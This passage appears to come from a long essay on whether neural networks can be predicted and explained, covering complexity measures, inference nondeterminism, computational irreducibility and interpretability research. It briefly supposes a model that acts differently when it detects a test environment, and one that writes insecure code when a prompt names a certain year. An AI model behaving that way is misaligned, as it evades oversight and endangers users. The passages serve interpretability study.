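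A memorized table of 2,554 sums, 20 percent of the total, takes about 17,400 bits. Doubling the number of examples doubles the size of the table but doesn't change the length of the rule for addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) uses the same contrast to explain why a network with enough data might learn the general solution instead of memorizing.

Ordinary file compression hardly reveals the change, because most of what the weights store is noise left over from random initialization and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed as much detail as they could without changing the training loss by more than a chosen amount. They simplified the weight matrices, rounded the numbers and compressed the result with a standard program. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods. This approach partly answers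 the objection that the observer decides what counts as a regularity, because a detail counts here only if the loss depends on it.

In networks trained with regularization, which penalizes large or complicated weights, complexity rose during memorization and fell as the networks began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization stayed complex and never generalized. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also found that geometric and algorithmic estimates of complexity fell together when networks learned modular arithmetic.

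The comparison between the two groups of networks doesn't show that falling complexity causes generalization. Regularization directly lowers complexity, and one of the penalties that DeMoss and colleagues used targets the same property of the weight matrices that their compression exploits. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that researchers have observed grokking without regularization. The rise and fall of complexity within a single regularized network is better evidence of a connection, because it doesn't depend on comparing different networks.

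The main experiments also permitted a large change in loss. The limit was 1, which is enough to lower the probability that a network gives the right answer from nearly 100 percent to about 37 percent. But the rise and fall also appeared with other limits.

DeMoss and colleagues also hoped to use the measure to guarantee a limit on a network's error on new examples. The theorem they used sets that limit at the training error plus a term that grows with the network's complexity and shrinks with the number of training examples. With 2,554 training examples, that term is below 1, the highest possible error rate, only if the network fits into less than about a kilobyte. None of their networks was close to that small, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, even for networks that answered every new example correctly.

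### Structure for an observer with limited time

The measures in the first half of this section ignore how long it takes to find a pattern. Encryption software, for example, can expand a short secret key into a million bits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low, because a short program and the key reproduce them, but no feasible test is known that can distinguish them from random bits without the key.

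Finzi and colleagues define a measure that depends on the available computation. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, they choose the program P* that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy. If good pseudorandom generators exist, their output provably has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity.

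Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to make two estimates. The simpler one is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. If the loss averages half a bit per token above its final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits. The more rigorous method records how to retrain a network on text generated by another one. It is typically 2 to 10 times slower, and its estimates are usually several times smaller, although the two methods mostly rank datasets alike. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method gives a signal that takes little enough compute to steer training from one batch of data to the next.

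Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict almost everything, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they learned nothing, so entropy was high and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. Epiplexity was therefore highest between the predictable and unpredictable extremes, as the coffee example requires, even though all three rules are about equally short.

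The result for rule 54 also depends on the observer's computing budget. A network that has to predict the final row directly learns more about the moving patterns as its budget grows. But once the budget passes a certain threshold, a network that works through the steps one at a time does better, and the estimated epiplexity drops sharply because the best description is then just the rule.

In tests on real data with models of up to 160 million weights, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random detail. In another experiment, language models learned from chess games that listed either the moves or the final position first. Listing the position first led to higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, those models solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were better at judging which side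 was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, because the network may have learned the wrong structure for it.

### Can a measure tell learning from memorizing?

Suppose three networks have the same size and design, but one has random weights, one has memorized its training examples, and one has learned a general rule. Epiplexity describes data, so it is not designed to tell these networks apart. Its simpler estimator assumes that the network is trained on fresh examples, and could count memorization as structure if the network trained repeatedly on the same ones. The local learning coefficient should be lower for a general rule than for a memorized table, but the Pythia experiments did not compare such networks.

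DeMoss and colleagues' method separates the memorizing network from the generalizing one, at least for modular arithmetic, and needs only the training examples. It gives little advance warning, because complexity falls as generalization begins, and a test on new examples would also reveal the difference. A network with random weights should also get a low score, since its loss is so high that almost any simple set of weights would match it, so the complexity score has to be read together with the loss. The memorizing network gets the highest score of the three, so the method behaves like Kolmogorov complexity with the useless detail removed, not like a measure of organization.

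The distinction is also less clear in a language model, which has to both memorize that Paris is the capital of France and learn general rules of grammar. The estimated λ generally rose during training in the Pythia models, but we cannot tell from a single total how much of the rise came from facts and how much from rules.

The grokking results offer some encouragement that a network's complexity predicts how hard it is to explain. The simpler network is the one that has learned the general solution, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* identifies that solution as a particular algorithm based on Fourier analysis. But one family of arithmetic tasks can't establish the relationship. A proper test would measure the complexity of many networks in advance, then record how much of each one researchers could explain with the same effort. Rule 54 is a reason to doubt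 that the relationship would be simple. Its shortest description is the rule itself, which fits on one line, but someone who wants to know why a certain pattern appeared after 48 steps may learn more from the longer account of how moving patterns collide.

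## If every weight can be read, what could still prevent precise prediction?

Developers can record every weight in their own networks and every activation for a given input, so they don't lack facts about the network in the way Hayek thought economists would always lack facts about the economy. Anyone who has the weights and the input can predict the output by running a copy. Precise prediction fails mostly because nobody knows the future inputs, and because each run shows only what the network does with one input. Rounding errors and chaos matter less than they seem to. Some writers also argue that there is no faster way to find a network's output than to run the whole computation, but nobody has proved this for a trained network, and it would rule out less than they suggest.

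### Inputs nobody has seen yet

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A developer who tested a billion of them every second for a century would cover fewer than one in 10⁷⁵. Nearly all are gibberish, but the developer can't list in advance the sensible ones that people will type.

The problem is worse for an agent, a model that takes actions such as opening a web page and receives the results as new input. If each result could take ten forms, there would be 10²⁰ possible histories after twenty actions. To predict which one will occur, the developer needs copies of both the model and the environment. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), an essay on AI safety, argues that even when the environment is fully specified, the most efficient way to predict an agent's behavior is to run the agent in it. One reply adds that the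 real environment is far too large for any computer to simulate.

If we can read every weight, Hayek's data problem concerns the system's surroundings rather than the system itself. For example, a coffee-trading agent's next order depends on tomorrow's price, which we can't learn by inspecting the agent's weights.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A copy may also give a different output from the original for the same input. The random choice of tokens doesn't explain this, because the random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Users can also set the "temperature" to 0 so that the software always chooses the most probable token, which in theory fixes the output.

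Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gave a large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the huge number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The main cause of the differences is that servers process several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the software divides up long sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab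 showed that the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, isn't the main cause, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect a model's output by running four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both variations fell to zero on that test and were small on the others.

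Operators can remove numerical nondeterminism if they accept slower service. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42, or by 61.5 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a later version, which also lets users fix the seed of each request. Numerical nondeterminism is a problem for outsiders who use a model over the internet, but it results from engineering choices, not from the network's complexity.

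### Chaos without organization

Small differences can grow into large ones, which is easy to confuse with organized complexity. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that chaos and complexity are distinct concepts. The rule discussed earlier, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x), is chaotic but has only one variable and no parts to organize.

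A change of variable shows how fast a small error grows under this rule. Write x as sin²θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step just doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, reaches 10⁻¹⁶ · 2⁵³ ≈ 0.9 after 53 steps. By then the calculated value is useless as a prediction.

The same substitution gives the long-run distribution exactly. For almost every starting point, the doubled angles spread evenly around the circle, so the fraction of time that x spends below a value a is (2/π)·arcsin √a. For a = 0.25, this gives the one third mentioned earlier. The substitution also gives the value after n steps as sin²(2ⁿθ₀), where θ₀ is the starting angle. Someone who knew the starting point to enough digits could therefore calculate step 1,000 without calculating the steps before it. Because the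 system is chaotic, predicting each additional step requires roughly one more binary digit of the starting point.

This matters for the atmosphere, which nobody can measure precisely enough. It matters much less for a network, because its weights and inputs are finite strings of digits that a developer can copy without error.

Organization without chaos is common too. A calculator chip has thousands of transistors that must be connected in a particular way, but its circuits correct small disturbances in voltage.

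Text generation falls between the two. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, so small differences in probability between runs change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.8 to 43.9 percent in one run, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. Rounding errors of this size would not change the choice if the top token had a probability of 90 percent. But once two runs choose different tokens, every later token depends on a different text.

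How much the split matters depends on what someone wants to predict. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. On a mathematics problem, a small change of wording can lead to a different answer, but average accuracy over many problems is steadier. The model whose accuracy varied by 9 points on 30 problems varied by about 1 point on 500.

### What a copy doesn't explain

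Scheall distinguished missing data from an incomplete theory, such as a theory of coffee prices that omits tea. A network's weights and design are a complete theory in this sense, because they omit nothing that affects its output apart from the numerical details above. But they are of little use for questions about many inputs at once, such as whether a model would ever help someone build a weapon. Answering them with a copy of the network requires running the inputs one by one.

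To answer such questions, people need a shorter description that covers many inputs. For example, the unit from the first section, with weights 0.5 and −1.5, a bias of 1 and a ReLU, outputs zero whenever the second input is at least a third of the first plus two thirds. This rule covers infinitely many inputs, and no one has to run the unit to apply it. But 100 such units can be on or off in up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a description of the whole network may need to include many of them separately.

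Sometimes a network can be described much more briefly. Once researchers found that a network trained on modular arithmetic had learned a general method of addition, they could predict its answers without running it. So prediction is difficult because we lack a theory, though we may find one later. The argument from computational irreducibility is that no such theory exists for most networks.

### The argument from irreducible computation

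A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with much less computation than it takes to run the process. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, introduced the idea in the 1980s while studying cellular automata, such as the rows of cells in the epiplexity experiments. He applies it to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024).

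Wolfram's evidence comes from very small models that he could draw in full. In one experiment, he looked for a three-color automaton whose pattern would die out after exactly 40 steps. Its rule has 27 entries, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbors. He began with a rule that did nothing, changed one entry at random, discarded changes that moved the lifetime further from 40, and repeated this until he reached the target. Different runs found different rules, and none of the resulting patterns looked engineered. In a related experiment, a person could easily build a simple solution by hand, but the random search usually found a complicated one.

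He concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building mechanisms. Someone might build a wall in a similar way, by fitting together whatever stones are lying around. Requiring the computation to be understandable would exclude the irreducible processes that, in his view, make machine learning powerful. Anyone can trace a network's individual steps, but in general there would be no higher-level account of why they work.

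In *On AI "Black Boxes"* (2024), an essay on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball describes neural networks as emergent orders, Hayek's term for organized systems that nobody designed, such as markets. Researchers can measure everything inside a network exactly, but Ball expects that some of it will never have a rational explanation. He therefore warns against laws that demand perfect explainability. He still expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable.

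*The limited upside of interpretability* draws the stronger practical conclusion that inspecting circuits is unlikely to provide reliable predictions in time to be useful for safety. It compares an advanced AI system in its environment to an ecosystem, where simplified models can make robust predictions, but only about a narrow range of things. The essay's example is Ronald Fisher's principle that most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring, a precise prediction that leaves out nearly everything else about those species. The essay therefore argues for simple safety plans, such as limiting the actions available to a system.

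### Does it apply to trained networks?

Wolfram's experiments show that a search can find solutions with no visible mechanism. But a task like surviving for exactly 40 steps has no underlying rule to discover, whereas addition has one. The network that learned modular arithmetic also looked inexplicable until researchers worked out its method, so apparent complexity is only weak evidence that a network has no simple description.

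The computation needed to run a network also fits the concept poorly. A transformer with seven billion weights performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight, plus some work to compare the token with earlier ones. The developer knows this amount before the run and has the resources to repeat it on a copy. Some of the computation is unnecessary when an approximate answer will do, since certain models can lose many of their layers and still answer most test questions.

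Irreducibility is more plausible when a model generates a long text, because each token becomes part of the next input and the number of steps has no fixed limit. If a model correctly works through an irreducible automaton step by step, predicting its final answer is as hard as running the automaton. The developer can still predict the answer by running a copy of the model in advance or on a faster machine, but irreducibility limits how much computation any prediction can save.

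Computational irreducibility has proved hard to define precisely. Under the simplest definition, a process is irreducible if the only way to know step n is to go through all the steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a process would then count as reducible if someone could reach step n through a series of slightly different steps, even if this saved no work. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a more robust definition, which requires any method of calculation to follow approximately the same path as the process. They proved that no method can compute the final state of such a process faster than simulating it.

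Proving that a given system meets such a definition is difficult. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) distinguishes between a shortcut that doesn't exist and one that nobody has found. It also cites a theorem by Manuel Blum that, for some problems, for every algorithm there is a significantly faster one, so there is no best algorithm to compare with. To show that a trained network is irreducible, someone would have to rule out every possible shortcut. Wolfram writes only that we can expect the processes in his models to be irreducible.

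### Predictable features of irreducible systems

The more important objection is that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have features that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such features in the 256 simplest cellular automata, whose cells are either on or off. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol and checked whether the symbols followed a rule of their own. The condition is

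C(run A for T·t steps) = run B for t steps from C(start)

Here A is the original automaton, B is the simplified one, C is the operation that turns blocks into symbols, and T is the number of original steps per simplified step. If the condition holds for every starting row, people can use B to predict the blocks exactly while ignoring the cells inside them. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified versions of 240 of the 256 automata.

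Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. We can divide its row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three cells are on. Three steps later, a block is full only if it and both of its neighbors were full at the start. A run of 11 full blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps and is gone after 18 steps, regardless of the cells around it. This prediction is exact and requires almost no computation.

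Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, however. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one such proof among the 256 rules, for rule 110, which can carry out any computation given the right starting row. They did find a predictable feature of rule 110, but it is trivial. The sequence 01010 can be present at the start but never appears afterward. Like Hayek's example that horses will not give birth to winged foals, this prediction is true but tells us very little about what will happen.

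To show that a predictable feature can be less trivial, they combined two automata so that each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows a simple rule. The combined automaton is irreducible, yet its digits are easy to predict. This proves the point in principle, but the example is artificial because the letters never affect the digits. For 16 of the rules, they found no simplified version and didn't know whether none exists or their computers were too slow to find one.

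*Prediction* (2010) notes that the roughly 10²⁵ gas molecules in an office all follow chaotic paths that become unpredictable after a few collisions. The gas's temperature and pressure are still predictable. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducible behavior, and says the question is whether those pockets include anything people care about.

Irreducibility doesn't answer this question for neural networks. One reply to *The limited upside of interpretability* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a computation that checks whether the model is in a test environment, and learn that the model behaves very differently when they change the result. They could then predict something important about its behavior outside the tests without predicting each action. The reply calls this scenario optimistic, but the irreducibility argument doesn't rule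 it out. Another reply points out that people would also count as irreducible by the essay's standard, yet knowing someone's goals and habits often helps us predict what they will do. The essay's author agreed that such predictions would be useful, but doubted that researchers could reliably extract goals from a network's internals and use them to predict its behavior in unfamiliar environments.

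The essay's historical evidence is also fairly weak. It attributes the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, to irreducibility. Several replies suggest that poor management and excessive ambition could explain the failure just as well. They add that researchers can read every connection in a neural network, repeat an experiment on identical copies and know everything the network learned from, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain.

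### Predicting what training will produce

Predicting which weights a training run will produce is harder than predicting what a network with fixed weights will do, because running a copy means repeating the whole training run. Developers need this prediction if they want to know what a model will be like before they create it.

Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for not understanding the training process, which is different from not knowing why a finished network gives a certain answer. Researchers have the data, the learning algorithm and the initial weights, so limited access can't be the reason. Stein and Raidl attribute the opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

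One possible obstacle is sensitivity to the initial weights. In one experiment, changing the spread of the initial random weights determined whether a network learned at all. In another, different methods of setting the initial weights changed the error rate by up to 12 percentage points. But these experiments changed the distribution that the weights came from, not the particular values drawn from it, so they don't show chaos like that of the map 4x(1 − x). A theory of averages can also often account for the effect of a distribution.

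Training also involves feedback, because each weight's next change depends on all the other weights and then affects how they change. Stein and Raidl argue that this may be why nobody has a useful formula for the detailed path of the weights in realistic networks, which leaves researchers to rely on experiments and statistics. But feedback cannot be the whole reason, because it is also present in the infinitely wide networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly.

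Finally, what a network learns depends on the training data and their order. Stein and Raidl cite a study by Koh and Liang in which an invisible change to one training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed the change to have that effect, so the study is weak evidence about typical small changes. But it shows that looking through the training data isn't a reliable way to predict what a network will learn.

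Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. They don't prove that training has no simpler description, and they recommend looking for a suitable level of coarse-graining. In Wolfram's experiments, the search for a pattern that lasts 40 steps repeatedly succeeded, although each series of random changes led to a different rule. An observer could have predicted that the search would succeed, but not which rule it would find. A coarse-grained description of training might allow similar predictions.

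## Must a full explanation of a network be too long for a person to understand?

A description that reproduced everything a large language model does would be far too long for anyone to read, because such models store many separate facts. But people can often answer a particular question about a model without such a description. Even a short description can be hard to understand, since researchers have failed to fully understand a network whose weights fit into less than a kilobyte.

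### The compression argument

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability has two aims that conflict. Researchers want a detailed account of a huge model, and they want it short enough for a person to hold in mind. The argument has four premises:

- The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes.
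- A person can work with only about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
- If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, a far smaller and more efficient model could probably do the same job.
- Anyone who shortens the description anyway loses the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers, and these are often where the risks lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago. This is good evidence that simple rules are hard to find by hand, but it doesn't establish how long the shortest adequate description is.

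### How much a network stores

A model's file size overstates how much the model has stored, because many of the digits in its weights may make no difference. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small language models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Suppose each token is one of 2,048 equally likely options, so that recording it takes 11 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, someone who has the model needs only 1 more bit, so the model has stored the other 10. They added up the stored bits for larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit numbers for the weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

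A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes if the weights are 16-bit numbers. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. As text, with one byte per character and 3,000 characters per page, that would fill 150 million pages. Reading them at two minutes per page, without sleeping, would take about 570 years.

But the rate depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers stored only about 0.78 bits per weight when they memorized random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models trained on invented biographies stored 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. A trillion weights could then hold about 98 to 450 gigabytes, assuming that rates from much smaller models still apply.

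These figures are capacities, and a model trained on ordinary text doesn't use all of its capacity to memorize details. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't have memorized most of its training text. In their experiments on real text, models memorized until they reached capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns instead. Still, the first premise is roughly right, because even 98 gigabytes is 98 million times the size of a paragraph.

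### How far models shrink

Developers can shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, or by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Better data and designs also let a new small model match an older large one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a proposed "densing law", by which capability per weight doubles about every 3.5 months. Li also writes that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on common tests. The two claims don't agree, because doubling every 3.5 months would shrink a model about 1,200-fold in three years, not tenfold. But even at the faster rate, a model matching the 70-billion-weight one would have about 58 million weights, which take up more than 100 megabytes.

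Li argues that only skills such as reasoning and following instructions shrink in this way. A model can't work out from general knowledge that a certain Chinese university's hacking contest began in 2014. If the plausible founding years cover about five centuries, the answer takes about 9 bits, however well the model is designed.

To test this, Li asked models 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure facts. Among 93 models of known size, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights, and newer models did not do noticeably better than older ones of the same size. The relation to size is probably less neat than it looks, because Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. The general point is still plausible, since no method can compress unrelated facts below the information they contain.

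### Long lists, short answers

Stored facts make a full description of a model long, but not necessarily hard to understand. A table of a million founding years takes about 1.1 megabytes at 9 bits each, but one sentence can explain that the model finds a name in the table and returns the year. A person can understand this without reading every entry, as with a telephone directory.

This reply assumes that networks store facts in a uniform way. Li cites research that describes certain layers of a transformer as lookup tables. But *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not show researchers where to edit it. Networks may therefore store facts less uniformly than the comparison with a directory suggests.

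People also understand many things that they can't hold in mind at once. An engineer can consult the plans of an aircraft one system at a time. Vilas and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation of a network can be complete at one level while ignoring the details of another. Researchers have explained how language models retrieve facts, for example, in terms of large modules, without describing the units inside them. This works if the parts affect one another in only a few ways, or if the reader knows which parts matter for a question. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and if most pairs interacted in their own way, reading about the parts separately would not be enough.

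The compression argument also treats an explanation as a small copy of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead define a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. They think good explanations compress what they explain, but that compression isn't enough. A zip file reproduces a document exactly in fewer bits without helping anyone understand it. Unlike a copy, an answer can leave out nearly all of the model. To explain why a model gave 2014 as the contest's first year, researchers need the mechanism that looks up facts and this one fact, but not the other facts in the table.

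Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate steps of a faithful explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, so a short account that only predicts the output doesn't count. They concede that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalize. The conjecture doesn't cover memorized facts, so it is compatible with everything Li found about storage. But they argue only that the field needs the conjecture, which isn't evidence that it is true.

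The limit on human memory therefore applies to each answer, not to everything people can learn about a model. So the compression argument doesn't rule out partial explanations, though it still applies to the goal of giving someone the whole computation at once.

### Rare cases

These replies weaken the premise about edge cases less than they weaken the other premises. A summary that is right on 99.99 percent of inputs would still be wrong 100,000 times over a billion requests, possibly on the requests that matter most. And whether a model will *ever* do something dangerous depends on all of its parts.

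A rare behavior can have a short description. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. That sentence describes the behavior completely, however rarely it occurs. Researchers who judge a summary only by its average accuracy may leave the behavior out, but a search for exceptions might find it. A short explanation therefore has to omit edge cases only when they have no pattern in common, and nobody knows what share of the dangerous ones lack a pattern.

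### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a short explanation exists, researchers have to find it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how the work needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. It covers multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers like those described in the first section. Transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons.

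One version of the problem is to decide, for a single input, whether some set of at most 20 of a network's 1,000 units can reproduce the network's output without the rest. There are about 3·10⁴¹ sets of exactly 20 units, but a computer can check any proposed set quickly by running it. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP. Adolfi and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest in the class. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

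In the global version, the task is to find a set of units that reproduces the network's output on every input. Here even checking a proposed set seems to be hard, because a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases. This version belongs to a class of problems called Σ₂ᵖ, which have the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, …?" and which computer scientists believe to be harder still. Many versions of the problem remain hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, or if the network's depth is limited.

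These results describe the worst case across all possible networks, including ones built to encode a difficult puzzle, and training may seldom produce such networks. Software already solves many large practical cases of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit searches into a form that this software accepts. A computer can also search for very small circuits by checking every combination, since there are only about 166 million ways to choose 3 units out of 1,000.

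Researchers can also settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and includes at least one unit that it can't lose without failing. To find one in a network of 1,024 units, they put the units in any order and consider deleting them one after another. The full network reproduces its own output and the empty one presumably doesn't, so some deletion must break it. They test the network with the first half of the units deleted. If it still works, they look for a break in the second half of the deletions, and otherwise in the first half. Repeating this finds a breaking point in ten tests. The search is fast because it looks for only one necessary unit, so the resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of units it could do without.

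Methods for real language models make a similar trade. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. The hardness results imply that no method this fast can find the smallest circuit in every network, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. But a researcher may only need a circuit small enough to study.

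### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how much computation an explanation of a network saves in proving the network's accuracy. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about how such a network works can prove its accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

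Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so a 50 gets about 41 times as much as a 47. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

Using part of this explanation, they could prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy by checking far fewer cases. If a network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the original sequence. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than checking everything, and guarantees at least 95.3 percent accuracy on average. A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2 percent. When they left out a step that relies on knowing which quantities barely vary, the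 guarantee fell to 34.9 percent with about the same number of operations.

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation isn't exactly true of the network. It treats one large table of attention values as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly right, but a proof has to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 errors of 0.01 each. In the worst case they add up to 1, whereas if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

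Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. In Weaver's terms, the explanation covers the organized part of the network and leaves a disorganized remainder. An average could probably describe the remainder well, but using it in a proof requires first proving that it applies. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a different obstacle, a long tail of meaningful exceptions, whereas here noise lengthens the proof. The networks were extremely simple, with a single layer of attention, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs didn't produce qualitatively new insights.

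### Treating the remainder as random

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, does not require proof. Its researchers use heuristic arguments, in which they keep the structure they have found and treat the rest as random unless someone finds a further connection. This gives them an estimate that can turn out to be wrong.

For example, if the weighted sum entering a single ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take about 3,400 random inputs.

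*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks with random weights. The method follows the distribution of the inputs from layer to layer, keeping only the low-order cumulants of the activations. These are the means, the covariances and, for greater precision, a few quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

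For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the method can reach the same error as sampling with about n times less computation, provided that the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method's squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. So, contrary to the compression argument, a description can leave out most of the details and still be informative about rare outcomes.

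All of these networks were untrained, however, so there was no learned structure for the method to miss.

### Networks smaller than a paragraph

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The center's researchers try to explain why a network is accurate by estimating its accuracy from the weights alone.

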